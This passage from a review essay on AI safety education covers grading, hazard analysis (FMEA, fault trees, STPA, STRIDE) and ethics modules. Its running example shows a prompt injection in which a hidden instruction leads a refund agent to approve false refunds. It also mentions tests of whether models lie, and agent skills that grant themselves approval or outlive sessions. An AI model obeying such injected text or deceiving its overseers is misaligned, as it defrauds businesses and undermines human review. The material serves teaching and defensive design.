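The second remedy meets the criterion, but the test supports only a limited claim. If 3 per cent of such attacks worked, 100 attacks would still all fail about one time in twenty (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048). To be similarly confident that the true rate is below 1 per cent, the team would need about 300 attacks, all unsuccessful. Even then, the figure would apply only to the kinds of attack the students had thought of. The better argument for the second remedy is that the program deciding on payment never sees the attacker's words. An attacker could still send back an empty box, and a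 hazard analysis (a systematic search for ways harm could occur) might reveal this route.

A Shibaura team would stop after planning the test and remedy, while a Harvard team would be expected to run the experiment. This matters here because the first remedy sounds sensible, and the students would have to run the test to find out that it hurts honest customers.

### Grading when a model can do the homework

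A language model could write a passable version of that whole project, including invented results. *Toward AI-Resilient Assessment in Computer Science Courses in an AI-Native World* (Shrivastava, 2026) cites a survey in which 94 per cent of British undergraduates said they used generative AI to help with assessed work. A ban would be hard to enforce because teachers can't reliably detect AI use, and it would prepare students poorly for jobs in which they will use AI every day.

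Harvard encouraged students to use AI as much as they could and raised its expectations to match. The head teaching assistant wanted tasks that are hard to do but easy to check. Reproducing the main graph of a published paper is one such task, because a teacher can compare the two graphs at a glance. Students also had to include a variation, so they couldn't just run a coding agent on the paper's original code. The teaching assistant warned that better AI tools might make even this too easy, and coding agents have improved considerably since the end of 2025.

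Harvard also required every group to discuss its final project with a member of staff, usually for half an hour. These conversations are hard to fake, because a teacher can ask why the team chose 95 honest customers as its threshold or what would happen if attackers wrote in another language. But they take a lot of time in large classes. A 15-minute oral exam for each of 400 students would take 100 hours.

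In spring 2026, Pisan tried teaching an introductory AI course without exams. The 46 students had to use AI but were meant to write their reflections in their own voice. In-class exercises counted for 20 per cent of the grade, weekly projects for 40 and a team project for 40. Pisan reasoned that a model can imitate a student's account of how they worked but cannot honestly supply one. That is true, but a teacher may not be able to tell the difference. When Pisan asked the students to design a fair grading policy for such a course, most of the seven groups included exams.

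Other teachers have kept exams or made them stricter. UC San Diego's *DSC 291 Safety in Generative AI (Fall 2025)* gives a quarter of the grade to a final quiz. Shrivastava notes that Princeton decided in 2026 to supervise all in-person exams, ending a long tradition of trusting students' honour. A supervised exam can show whether a student understands why an agent obeys a false approval, but it is much worse at showing whether she can plan a good evaluation over several weeks.

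Shrivastava proposes grading only what students achieve beyond what AI can do by itself. The teacher first has AI models produce a set of solutions and publishes the best trade-offs among their scores. A student earns extra credit for a solution that improves on those trade-offs. The proposal measures the improvement as an area:

surplus = area covered by the AI solutions and the student's together − area covered by the AI solutions alone

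Suppose students build a filter against prompt injection, scored on the share of attacks it blocks and the share of honest messages it lets through. The best AI-made filters score (0.9, 0.6) and (0.7, 0.8). On a graph, each covers the rectangle between the origin and its point. Together they cover an area of 0.54 + 0.56 − 0.42 = 0.68, where 0.42 is the overlap. A student's filter that scores (0.85, 0.75) adds a new square of 0.15 × 0.15, a surplus of 0.0225. A filter that scores (0.7, 0.6) adds no area, even if the student wrote it entirely by hand.

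Scoring students' code against a baseline removes the need to find out who wrote it, but the score alone can't show that the student learned anything. A student with a newer model than the teacher's might beat the baseline without understanding how. Shrivastava therefore suggests combining the score with design reports, records of the student's prompts or oral checks. He planned to try the method at Rice University in autumn 2026, in an assignment on Bloom filters, compact data structures for checking whether an item is probably in a set. The method would be harder to use in much of AI safety, where part of the student's job is to work out what to measure.

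### Present harms and loss of control

Teachers disagree about how to divide time between harms that AI already causes and loss of control, the possibility that people will become unable to correct or shut down powerful AI systems. UMass Amherst's *COMPSCI 684 Trustworthy & Responsible AI* (2026) concentrates on privacy, security, social and environmental risks. *Trustworthy AI, Spring 2026*, a course introduced by the computer scientist Robert Pless, includes sessions on product liability, research integrity and food aid, and one on human oversight of AI training. The Fields Institute's course, by contrast, has a week on agency and decision theory that includes power-seeking and corrigibility.

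Teachers who prefer to focus on present harms can point out that students can observe them, test for them and see whether a remedy works. Most graduates will also work on ordinary products. If they build software for schools in Europe, for example, the EU's AI Act may require them to keep logs and arrange human oversight. Some researchers go further and argue that talk of future catastrophe does damage. In 2023 Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors wrote that it distracts from the harm companies are doing now by exploiting workers, building biased systems and concentrating power.

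The case for teaching loss of control is that people might be unable to regain control of an AI system, whereas a company can repair a biased hiring tool after the first complaints. Engineers would therefore need to learn about the danger before there is conclusive evidence of it. Students who graduate in 2027 may also work into the 2060s, so a syllabus limited to today's harms could become outdated early in their careers.

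Both sides worry about the influence of AI companies. A reader commenting on the Harvard teaching assistant's article feared that a course close to OpenAI would dismiss the dangers of recursive self-improvement and focus on immediate harms that could embarrass the company. Another reader replied that the connection is acceptable if the teacher makes clear that many reasonable people consider such companies irresponsible. Harvard's course page discloses Barak's job at OpenAI as a potential conflict of interest. Critics on the other side suspect that warnings about all-powerful AI help companies by making their products sound impressive.

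Some lessons serve both purposes. *AI Governance in Higher Education* (Weuts, Bleher and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures into five types: flawed data, flawed goals, poor generalisation, human misuse and weak oversight. A flawed goal can produce an agent that apologises too much or, in a far more capable system, one that deceives the people supervising it. The plan for Harvard's 2025 session on scheming was to give models impossible tasks or conflicting objectives and see whether they lied. Students can run this experiment today, and it bears on loss of control. Pisan's students played Universal Paperclips, a browser game in which the player acts as a machine that makes paperclips regardless of the consequences, and then wrote about who is to blame when a system perfectly fulfils a bad goal.

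Teachers have to divide a course's hours among many topics. In *Call for suggestions*, written before the first Harvard course, Barak wanted to include malfunction, misuse, surveillance, bias, arms races, misalignment and loss of control, along with lessons from aviation, drug safety and nuclear arms control. He acknowledged that his wishes were "somewhat conflicting". Judging by their titles, four of the 13 lectures in 2025 were mainly about social effects and policy, and two were about self-improvement and scheming. Most of the others covered technical methods that apply to both groups of topics.

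How much of a course to spend on loss of control should depend on what its students will go on to do, since neither students' own worries nor research on teaching settles the question. In a 2021 survey of Japanese students that Tan and colleagues reproduce, 58 per cent named unemployment as their main moral concern about AI, while malicious AI and AI mistakes each got 3 per cent. Weuts and colleagues found little solid evidence about which approaches to AI ethics education work. Future product engineers have good reason to spend most of their time on failures they can reproduce and fix, with enough on loss of control to follow the argument. Future safety researchers need much more on loss of control, because few other people will work on the problem. Harvard's students asked for more time to question the guest speakers and challenge their claims, which would improve either kind of course.

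## Risk analysis methods students can use in design

The students in the refund project tested an agent that already existed, but a hazard analysis can start earlier, while the agent is still a sketch and easy to change. According to *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), safety engineering took shape around the Second World War, when military operators recognised that many accidents came from avoidable design flaws. Its methods differ mainly in whether the analyst starts with the parts of a system, an accident, the commands that pass between the parts, or an attacker.

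Students can try all of these methods on one invented design. An online shop uses an AI agent to handle refunds. The agent reads each request, decides whether the shop owes the customer money and writes a short summary. A human reviewer reads the summary and approves or rejects the refund. If the reviewer approves, the agent sends an order to the payment service, which pays the customer and sends back a confirmation. The shop gets 200,000 requests a year.

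### Starting with the parts

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works upwards from the components. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, divide it into four steps. The analyst sets the scope, lists the ways each part could fail, and works out the causes and effects of each failure. She then scores every failure for severity, for how often it is likely to occur and for how hard it is to detect. Multiplying the three scores gives a risk priority number, which helps her decide what to fix first. With scores from 1 to 10, a student's table might look like this:

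| Part | Failure | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Approves without reading | A false refund goes out | 4 | 6 | 7 | 168 |
| Model | Treats a report of a smoking charger as routine | A fire in the customer's home | 10 | 2 | 8 | 160 |
| Model | Obeys an instruction hidden in a request | The reviewer gets a false refund to approve | 4 | 5 | 6 | 120 |
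| Payment service | Confirms a payment late | The customer waits | 2 | 4 | 2 | 16 |

The table is easy to fill in, and it makes students think about every part, including the human one. The priority numbers need more care. The fire ranks just below the careless reviewer because multiplying the scores can place a frequent nuisance above a rare disaster. A sensible team would look first at anything with a severity of 10, whatever its priority number. The late confirmation ranks last because, on its own, it only makes a customer wait. Ranking it last is a mistake, but students won't discover this by looking at one part at a time.

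### Starting with the accident

A fault tree works in the other direction. Bell Laboratories developed the method in the early 1960s for a study of the Minuteman missile. The analyst writes the accident at the top of the page, here "the shop pays a false refund". She writes the events that could cause it underneath, joined by AND if all of them must happen and by OR if any one is enough. She breaks each event down in the same way until she reaches causes she doesn't need to divide further. She then looks for the smallest combinations of causes that produce the accident, called minimal cut sets. If a set has only one member, that failure alone can cause the accident.

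One cut set for the refund agent has three members: a request carries a malicious instruction, the model obeys it, and the reviewer misses it. Suppose 1 request in 1,000 carries such an instruction, the model obeys 5 per cent of them, and the reviewer misses 10 per cent. If the failures are independent, the rate per request is

0.001 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.000005

or one loss a year at 200,000 requests. Of the 200 malicious requests that arrive, the model obeys 10 and the reviewer lets 1 through.

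The 10 per cent is the least reliable of the three figures. The reviewer sees only attacks that have already fooled the model, not a random sample, and these may have succeeded because they imitate the shop's own emails well. If messages that fool the model also fool the reviewer 60 per cent of the time, the shop loses money six times a year (0.001 × 0.05 × 0.60 × 200,000 = 6).

Testing the reviewer separately wouldn't reveal the problem. Suppose the reviewer sees 1,000 malicious requests, 50 of which would fool the model. The reviewer could miss 30 of those 50 but only 70 of the other 950, which makes 100 misses in total, or the same reassuring 10 per cent. Students have to test the reviewer on the requests that got past the model to get the figure they need.

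In *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) argue more generally that studying components separately and then combining the results works only if the components operate independently. They give the example of an aircraft battery whose manufacturer calculated that its cells would vent once in 10 million flight hours. In 2013, two of these batteries malfunctioned within two weeks.

A student may have no trustworthy failure probability for software. *MIL-STD-882E*, the US Department of Defense's system safety standard, calls the failure probability of a single software function "difficult at best" to determine and rules out basing it on historical data. Assessors instead consider how severe an accident could be and how much the software controls without anyone being able to step in. The standard is for military systems, so it applies to a shop only by analogy. It classes a loss of less than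 $100,000 as "negligible" and a death as "catastrophic", so six false refunds a year would fall into the lowest category, while one customer who keeps using a smoking charger could fall into the highest. The fault tree above leaves out the charger because the student put a different accident at the top.

### Starting with the commands

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a newer method, which the American engineer Nancy Leveson has developed since 2004. It treats safety as a control problem and covers accidents in which nothing breaks. Leveson and Thomas give the example of car ferries in Washington state. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled them if they moved while the engine was off. On a ferry, the cars moved with their engines off, so the devices disabled them as designed. The ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived.

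The analysis has four steps. The student first lists the losses that matter to anyone with a stake in the system, then the hazards that could lead to them. A hazard here is a system state that will cause a loss in the worst surrounding conditions. For the shop, the hazards might be that it pays money it doesn't owe, that a customer doesn't receive money they are owed, and that a customer keeps using a dangerous product after reporting it. The student rewrites each hazard as a safety constraint that rules it out, such as "The shop must not pay money it does not owe."

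Next, the student draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands to whom and what information comes back. The reviewer controls the agent by approving or rejecting refunds, and learns about each case from the agent's summary. The agent controls the payment service by sending payment orders, and receives a confirmation of the outcome.

In the third step, the student takes each command and looks for circumstances in which it would be unsafe. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four ways this can happen:

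| How the command goes wrong | Example in the refund system |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when it is needed | The agent sends no payment order for a customer who has returned a faulty charger |
| Giving it causes a hazard | The agent sends a payment order for an item that the customer still has |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The agent sends a second payment order before the first confirmation arrives |
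| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The reviewer lets the agent pay without approval during a product recall, and forgets to end the permission afterwards |

The last step is to explain how each of these could come about. The second payment order, for example, could result from a mismatch between two specifications. The payment service is allowed 60 seconds to confirm a payment, but the agent is required to try again after 30. If confirmation takes 45 seconds on a busy day, the agent treats the payment as failed and sends the order again, so the shop pays twice. No attacker is involved, the reviewer is right to approve the refund, and both pieces of software meet their specifications. If this happened with 1 refund in 10,000 and the shop paid 100,000 refunds a year, it would cause 10 losses a year, more than the attacks do. The shop would still pay twice even if all three rates in the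 fault tree were zero. The late confirmation, which scored 16 in the FMEA table, causes the loss only in combination with the agent's 30-second limit.

STPA also gives a reason for the 60 per cent. When the student checks the diagram for what information the reviewer has, they find only the agent's summary. If that summary includes an attacker's claim that "the manager has approved this refund", the reviewer has nothing to check it against. The two safeguards were never independent, because the reviewer relied on the agent's summary. Showing the reviewer the original request and the warehouse record would help more than telling the reviewer to be careful.

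*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) extends the point to AI systems in general, where a loss can occur even when every component in a control loop works properly. Some evidence from industry suggests that the analysis is worth the effort. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in an existing service. Google judged that the same analysis, done at the start, would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. It made that judgement in hindsight and without a comparison group, but the pilot took only a modest amount of staff time.

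### Starting with an attacker

Security engineers do the same work through threat modelling. The best-known scheme is Microsoft's STRIDE, named after the initials of six kinds of threat. Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024) describe the steps in *Introducing Systems Thinking as a Framework for Teaching and Assessing Threat Modeling*. The analyst diagrams how data flows through the system, divides the diagram into components and checks each one for the six kinds of threat. She then ranks the threats and plans a response to the important ones.

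In the refund system, an attacker could pose as another customer (spoofing) or alter a return record (tampering). A customer could deny having received a refund if the shop kept no log (repudiation). The agent could reveal someone's address (information disclosure), and thousands of fake requests could delay the real ones (denial of service). Prompt injection fits best under elevation of privilege, because it lets a customer use a power reserved for the shop.

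STRIDE gives beginners a checklist, which is useful when they have never thought like an attacker. However, it examines components one at a time, so Joshi and colleagues warn that it can miss threats from the connections between them. It also assumes there is an attacker. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a calendar agent that can cause harm without one. A user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, which clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and emails the user's colleagues about the change, revealing the reason for it.

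Doshi and colleagues adapt STPA to such agents. They list everyone the agent affects, ask what each person values, and turn each value into a possible loss. For example, the user values privacy, and the user's coworkers value prompt notice of changes. These values conflict, since an agent that never sent an email would leak nothing but would also never tell coworkers that a meeting had changed rooms. Writing both values down early keeps a student from solving one problem by causing the other, as happened in the refund project when the first remedy harmed honest customers.

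### Which remedy to prefer

*MIL-STD-882E* ranks remedies for a hazard from most to least effective: remove the hazard, limit it by changing the design, guard against it with an added device, warn people about it, and rely on procedures and training. Students who have found a hazard tend to add a warning or a new line in the agent's instructions, which safety engineers rank near the bottom.

To remove the route from a malicious message to a payment, the shop could let a simple program decide on payments from the warehouse record alone, as the team in the last section did. If that isn't practical, the shop could limit the damage by capping refunds that the agent handles at $50, so that six losses a year would cost at most $300. It could also add a guard, such as a filter for suspicious messages. A filter that stopped 80 per cent of attacks would seem to cut six losses to 1.2, but that figure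 is again correct only if messages able to fool the model and the reviewer are no better than others at fooling the filter. The shop could also add a warning, such as a red flag beside a suspicious request, or give reviewers an hour of training on prompt injection.

Training comes last on the list, but this refers to training people to live with a hazard that is already in the product. Teaching safety to designers is meant to help them make more use of the options at the top of the list.

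Doshi and colleagues turn the idea into four kinds of rule for an agent's actions. The designer forbids some actions, requires others, allows low-risk ones, and asks a person to confirm the rest. In the shop, the rules could forbid any payment without a warehouse record, require a log entry after each payment, allow refunds of up to $50 to the original card, and send larger refunds to the reviewer. The reviewer would also have fewer cases to read, which matters because people who get too many confirmation requests start approving them out of habit.

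Software outside the model has to enforce the rules, because a model that can misread a complaint can also misread a rule. To test the approach, Doshi and colleagues built a mathematical model of the calendar agent and had a program search every sequence of steps up to a set length. The program quickly found sequences that leaked private information when there were no rules, but found none once the rules were added, and the agent could still reschedule meetings. The result depends on correct labels, because the rule won't stop the email if nobody has marked the appointment as private. Doshi and colleagues had not yet built the enforcement software for real agents.

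### The safety case

The analyses produce lists and diagrams, but someone still has to decide whether the system is safe enough to use. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Students who have written a lab report already know part of the skill, claiming no more than the evidence supports.

For the refund agent, the main claim could be that it is acceptably safe for orders of up to $200 at this shop. Three smaller claims would support it:

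- No message can cause a payment for an item that the warehouse hasn't received. The evidence is that the payment program never reads messages, plus a test in which 300 attacks all failed.
- The shop never pays the same refund twice. The evidence is that each refund has its own number and that the payment service refused every repeated order in a test.
- A person sees every report of a dangerous product within an hour. The evidence is a trial with 200 such reports, of which the agent passed on 196.

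The third claim is false as written, because four reports got lost. The students must either improve the agent or make a weaker claim and explain why that claim is acceptable for a product that may catch fire. The first claim depends on the warehouse being right about what it received, so it doesn't rule out the empty-box trick. Setting the argument out like this lets a classmate attack it one line at a time, which is a good exercise.

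Mylius argues that without a systematic search for hazards, nobody can be highly confident that a safety case covers every significant risk. He found that frontier AI companies' published safety frameworks mentioned workshops, expert discussions and forecasting, but described no systematic method for identifying hazards. A student who can carry out an STPA would therefore bring something new to such a company, provided the company let her use the method.

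### How teachers are adapting the methods to AI

*An Experience Report on Teaching Students to Evaluate AI Agent Skills* (Wen, Chinn and Bai, 2026) describes a short exercise tried out in two security courses at the University of Washington Tacoma. A skill is an AI agent add-on containing written instructions, settings and sometimes a small program. Wen and colleagues treat installing one as an authorisation decision, because the agent may interpret the instructions differently each time and the skill stays active until the user removes it.

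Students examined three invented skills, each with a harmless program and a risk hidden in the instructions or settings. The first saved assignment reminders by adding them to its own instructions, where they could change what the agent did later. The second reduced requests for confirmation by treating related actions as already approved. The third kept the agent running after the user had finished work. For each skill, students described its parts, found what it allowed the agent to do, explained the risk, and chose to approve it, require changes or reject it. They ran an automatic scanner only after making this decision, and then reconsidered it. The exercise takes two classes of 60 to 90 minutes.

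The students' experience with code review was part of the problem, because they tended to conclude that a skill was safe when they found nothing wrong with its code. In a survey beforehand, only one of 11 respondents mentioned reading a skill's instructions. Afterwards, six of the 11 said they would have to check how the agent behaves as well as how the code runs. Average confidence in applying the review process rose from 2.7 to 4.2 out of 5.

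The 11 respondents were half of the 22 students enrolled, and Wen and colleagues describe the ratings as self-reported confidence, not measured learning. They didn't collect the worksheets, which would have shown whether students' decisions improved. The exercise was also easier than real life because every skill contained exactly one problem and the scanner always found it. Students never had to approve a safe skill or catch a dangerous one that the scanner had passed. Four respondents asked for harder or more varied examples. Even so, "What am I authorizing the agent to do?" is an excellent question for a designer, and asking it would have led students straight to the refund agent's power to pay.

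The University of Southern California's *Artificial Intelligence System Safety (AISYS)* is a four-and-a-half-day course that teaches hazard analysis to engineers and managers responsible for systems that use AI. The March 2026 session cost $3,300. Participants should already know the basics of system and software safety. They survey machine learning, agents and autonomous vehicles, then cover risk assessment and several kinds of hazard analysis, including one that examines the conditions in which a system is meant to operate. One stated aim is to establish that AI is "just another tool" among software functions.

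That attitude usefully encourages engineers to use methods they already trust. It is also risky because AI systems, unlike most software, can take instructions from the text they process. The course description doesn't mention a test of what participants can do afterwards, so it is unclear which lesson they learn.

Better evidence of how well students apply the methods comes from work on systems without AI agents. At Purdue University, Joshi and colleagues compared threat models from three runs of a software engineering course. In the first two, students learned only STRIDE and tended to overlook threats to the system as a whole. In the third, students also had a lecture on systems thinking, and they found and tried to deal with threats both to the whole system and to its parts. The lecture may explain only part of the improvement, because the third class also had a new modelling tool and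 its assignment asked for more detailed reasons, which would have given the graders more systems thinking to find.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner ran a more controlled comparison at the University of Stuttgart. They randomly divided 21 students into three groups and gave them three systems to analyse: train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each group used a different method on each system, after two hours of training in that method. The results were as follows:

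| Method | Share of safety requirements | Share of requirement types | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree | 23% | 40% | 88 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 minutes |
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |

STPA ranked as the most thorough method and the slowest, but Leveson and Thomas write that it has proved much less costly than older methods. Experience may explain the difference, though Leveson and Thomas are also promoting their own method.

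The three shares in the first column add up to 100 per cent. That would be unlikely if different groups had found some of the same requirements and the researchers had counted each only once, so the figures probably show how much each method contributed to one combined list. They don't mean that STPA found 44 per cent of all the requirements there were to find. Each method also had only three group reports. Still, the experiment shows that students can produce a usable analysis in about two hours after two hours of training, which is short enough to fit into an ordinary course.

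Language models can now draft these analyses, and the Purdue students were allowed to use them. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to such tools and finds hazards in them. For example, a tampered description of a system could steer the analysis, or a tool could send out a report with unresolved errors. A cautious teacher could have students do their own analysis first and then compare it with the model's, as Wen and colleagues did with the scanner.

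### Failures nobody has imagined

Critics can object that all these methods assume the analyst already knows what could go wrong. In an FMEA, someone has to name each failure, a fault tree starts from a specified accident, and STRIDE covers six categories of threat. But AI models have surprised even their developers, and hardly any student would have listed emergent misalignment, the effect that Harvard's applicants had to reproduce, before researchers discovered it.

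Leveson and Thomas reply that STPA can reveal "unknown unknowns" during development, and that its four kinds of unsafe command are provably complete. The first claim is persuasive, because the student identifies the unwanted command before looking for causes. If something outside the model enforces the rule that the shop must not pay for an item it hasn't received, the rule prevents such a payment whether the cause is prompt injection, a badly chosen reward or a fault that nobody yet understands.

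This completeness covers only the ways in which a command on the diagram can go wrong, and the student may have left out a command, a circumstance or a whole connection. For example, an agent with access to the shop's entire network might find a route to the payment service that is missing from the diagram. Doshi and colleagues therefore concentrate on agents with a single task and a few tools, for which a designer can still write precise rules.

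More capable systems need rules that allow for surprises. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) uses STPA to derive a rule that safeguards must always match or exceed the abilities of the model in use. The rule also requires the system to detect when the model is more capable than expected, and then either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model. Engineers can apply this rule without predicting the particular failure, but they need to measure the model's abilities reliably, which is itself a hard problem.

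The analysis also has to continue after launch. *MIL-STD-882E* requires programme offices to keep looking for hazards throughout a system's life, using accident reports and user feedback. For the shop, that would mean reopening the analysis whenever it switches to a new model, even if the old one never paid a false refund.

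## What ethics and safety lessons change in students, and whether it lasts

Students who can carry out a hazard analysis for a grade also need to be willing to do one when nobody asks. Researchers have studied this willingness mainly in engineering and computing ethics classes, so most of their findings apply to AI safety only by analogy. Surveys given just before and after a lesson usually show small improvements in students' beliefs or confidence. Studies that follow students for years have produced conflicting results on whether concern for the public fades during an engineering degree.

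### How an embedded module runs

Harvard's Embedded EthiCS programme brings philosophers into computer science courses. *Embedded EthiCS* (Grosz, Grant and colleagues, 2019) traces the programme to two elective courses on technology and ethics. Even students who cared a great deal about ethics lost sight of it once they were busy with a technical task. The programme therefore has students practise ethical reasoning in their technical courses, in the hope that it becomes a habit.

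A doctoral student or postdoctoral fellow in philosophy works with the course's teacher to find an ethical problem in the technical material. The philosopher then leads one or two class meetings about it and sets an assignment. In one machine learning course, the philosopher explained theories of wrongful discrimination, and the class discussed an employer whose hiring procedure had a sound business reason but produced results that correlated with applicants' race. For homework, students designed a fairer hiring algorithm and defended their choices.

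A module in a programming languages course came closer to AI safety. Students had been learning to verify that a program meets its design specification, and in the module they considered how a specification could also help a program behave in morally acceptable ways. A safety teacher could use the same class meeting to have students write a rule for the shop's refund agent and check whether the agent can break it.

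The computer science teacher typically spends about three hours on a module. A philosopher working 14 to 20 hours a week can handle three or four modules a term. Grosz and colleagues advise the computer science teacher to attend the session and count the assignment towards the grade, because students take both as signs that the subject is important.

Harvard first tried the modules in 14 courses in 2017 and 2018. In every course, more than 80 per cent of the students surveyed found the sessions interesting. Like the Shibaura survey, this one measured students' reactions.

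### What students say after a module

Kopec, Magnani and colleagues tried to measure changes in students' attitudes at Northeastern University in Boston (*The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education*). In one module, students discussed whom a self-driving car should put at risk when it can't protect everyone. They then listed the people such cars affect and looked for conflicts between those people's interests. In a second session they traced how bias could enter automated decisions, and for homework they analysed an AI application of their choice.

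Students in five courses rated a set of statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) before and after their modules in autumn 2021. Of 416 students, 189 gave a usable pair of answers. The averages were as follows:

| Statement, shortened | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology design involves values at many points | 3.87 | 4.21 | +0.34 |
| Designers should consider the moral implications of each choice | 4.57 | 4.65 | +0.08 |
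| Any design choice the law permits is morally permissible | 1.80 | 1.61 | −0.19 |
| Designers need to work with experts from many disciplines | 4.54 | 4.61 | +0.07 |
| Before I enrolled, I was sure I wanted to study computing | 3.63 | 3.71 | +0.08 |

The researchers included the last statement as a check, because no ethics lesson can change how sure students were before they enrolled. Agreement with it still rose by 0.08, as much as for the statement about moral implications, so a change of that size could be noise. Only responses to the first and third statements changed significantly more than responses to the check. The largest change, 0.34, is equivalent to about one student in three moving up one step.

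Before the module, 64 per cent of students already strongly agreed that designers should consider the moral implications of each choice, so their ratings could not rise. Kopec and colleagues suggest that a seven-point scale might have shown more of an effect. But if nearly everyone agrees with a statement before the lesson, agreement is probably a poor predictor of who will act on it.

Afterwards, students tended to agree that the module had made them better at noticing ethical issues (4.13) and more motivated to address them (4.03). They tended to disagree that it had improved their programming (2.58), so they weren't simply praising everything about the module. The last surveys closed within two weeks of the final session, too early to show whether any of this lasted.

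The University of Toronto's study had a comparison group, which Northeastern's lacked. Horton, McIlraith and colleagues (2022), in *Embedding Ethics in Computer Science Courses*, tested two modules on COVID-19 contact tracing in a second-level programming course. Students had to argue for an assigned party, such as health professionals or people who badly needed privacy. Somerset gives the figures in *Notes on 'Embedding Ethics in Computer Science Courses'*. The 217 students who had the modules and 624 students in another course answered six questions about their interest in ethical issues and their confidence in dealing with them. The first group's score rose from 28.1 to 32.4 out of 42, and the comparison group's rose from 27.9 to 28.2. The first group therefore gained 3.9 points more, or about two-thirds of a point per question.

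The comparison group hardly changed, so the passing of a term and answering the same survey twice can't explain much of the gain. However, students were not randomly assigned to the groups, and the comparison group had more women and more students who were the first in their families to go to university. A greater worry is that the survey measured interest and confidence, not whether students spotted more ethical issues.

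Horton and colleagues later studied students who had had modules in several courses. They concluded in 2023 that a modest number of modules spread over a degree may be enough to sustain students' attitudes and confidence, and that more are not necessarily better. Their 2024 results suggested that the modules had helped students recognise and handle ethical issues on work placements, though Horton and colleagues say this needs further study.

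*Embedded Ethics in CS* (Farghally, Seyam and Ellis, 2025) describes ethics assignments that Virginia Tech tried at three stages of its computer science degree in spring 2024. Second-year students debated who owns music made with AI. In a third-year course, students learned to calculate an algorithm's carbon footprint and wrote about discrimination in queues for donated organs. Final-year students had to identify the ethical risks of their own software projects and report how they had dealt with them.

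The researchers compared students' ratings at the start and end of term, without a comparison group. Among 444 second-year and 121 third-year students, confidence in reasoning about ethical issues and defending a position rose significantly. Among 38 final-year students, only one of six ratings rose significantly, the one about knowing how ethical issues might arise in their careers. Farghally and colleagues point to the small class and the ethics course these students had already taken. Another possible explanation is that working on a real project makes students less sure of themselves, which would be healthy but would look like a failure in a confidence survey.

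Only half the students in the two larger courses wanted similar assignments in other classes. An embedded module fits into a crowded degree more easily than a new course, but students still have to find time for it.

### When opinions stay the same but essays improve

*Expanding AI Ethics in Higher Education Technical Curricula* (Jayapal, Hammerman and Chaspari, 2025) looked at students' written reasoning as well as their opinions. The researchers added ethics to the lectures, homework and final project of a machine learning course, mostly for graduate students, at the University of Colorado Boulder. For the project, teams built a system to detect depression from speech, tested whether it leaked private information or worked less well for some groups, and tried to reduce its bias.

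Students rated 28 statements about AI ethics, and the researchers calculated four scores from the ratings. None of the scores changed significantly. The score for ethical design had little room to rise, because it started at 2.5 on a scale from −3 to 3.

The students also wrote short essays about three imagined systems. One estimated lung damage from X-rays, one listened for signs of depression through people's phones, and one picked the ten best job applicants from their CVs. The researchers graded how deeply students discussed each concern from 0 to 3. Students earned 1 point for writing only that privacy was a concern, 2 for explaining why it mattered for that system, and 3 for analysing a conflict, such as accuracy against privacy. The average rose from 1.4 to 1.6. If every concern had earned 1 or 2 points, this would be the same as students explaining six concerns in ten instead of four.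 They didn't raise significantly more concerns than before.

The improvement is modest and open to doubt. Of the 86 students invited, 38 answered the first survey, 66 the last and only 33 both, though those 33 improved slightly more, by 0.29 points. The study had no comparison group. The graders agreed on the depth of comments about fairness only about half the time, so they dropped that theme, one of the most important in AI ethics. They also could not check whether students had used AI to write the essays, a practice that might have become more common during the term.

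The essays are still better evidence of learning than the ratings, because students had to produce something. Essay depth was almost unrelated to the four opinion scores, with no correlation above 0.16. A teacher who used only a questionnaire would have concluded that the course achieved nothing.

### Foreseeing a harm that nobody has mentioned

Even the Colorado essays asked students directly for their concerns, but at work an engineer usually gets a list of features to build, with no mention of what could go wrong. *Psychological Measurement of Technology Ethics Education using the REGAIN Empirical Framework* (Foster-Hanson, Oktar and colleagues, 2025) argues that the standard tests don't measure the ability to foresee harm. The best known, the Defining Issues Test, presents a moral dilemma and grades how a person reasons about it, so the person doesn't have to notice the problem first.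 The paper gives the example of infinite scroll, the design that keeps loading new posts as a user moves down a page. Aza Raskin, who is credited with inventing it, has said that its effects were unforeseen.

Reasoning scores don't predict good conduct very well either. *Two Years Later* (Harding, Carpenter and Finelli, 2013) tested 450 American engineering students twice, two years apart. Their average score for moral reasoning rose from 33.0 to 38.2, above the national norm for final-year students. They did no better on five questions about professional ethics. The share who admitted cheating rose by 14 percentage points to 65 per cent, though more of them also did voluntary work. Moral reasoning tends to improve with age, so ethics lessons may explain little of the rise in scores.

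The Princeton framework, REGAIN, covers how students reason, how they judge their own reasoning, which goals they prioritize, whether they notice moral issues, what information they would seek, and what they think other developers normally do. To measure whether students notice moral issues, the researchers wrote two versions of each product description, one that spelled out the ethical concerns and one that didn't. Students first read two descriptions that left out the concerns and said what a developer should consider, before any question mentioned ethics.

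A safety teacher could adapt this to the refund agent. In the plain version, students would read that a shop wants an agent to answer complaints and reduce waiting times. The other version would add that customers sometimes report dangerous products. A student who thinks of the smoking charger only after reading the second version can judge the risk but didn't foresee it.

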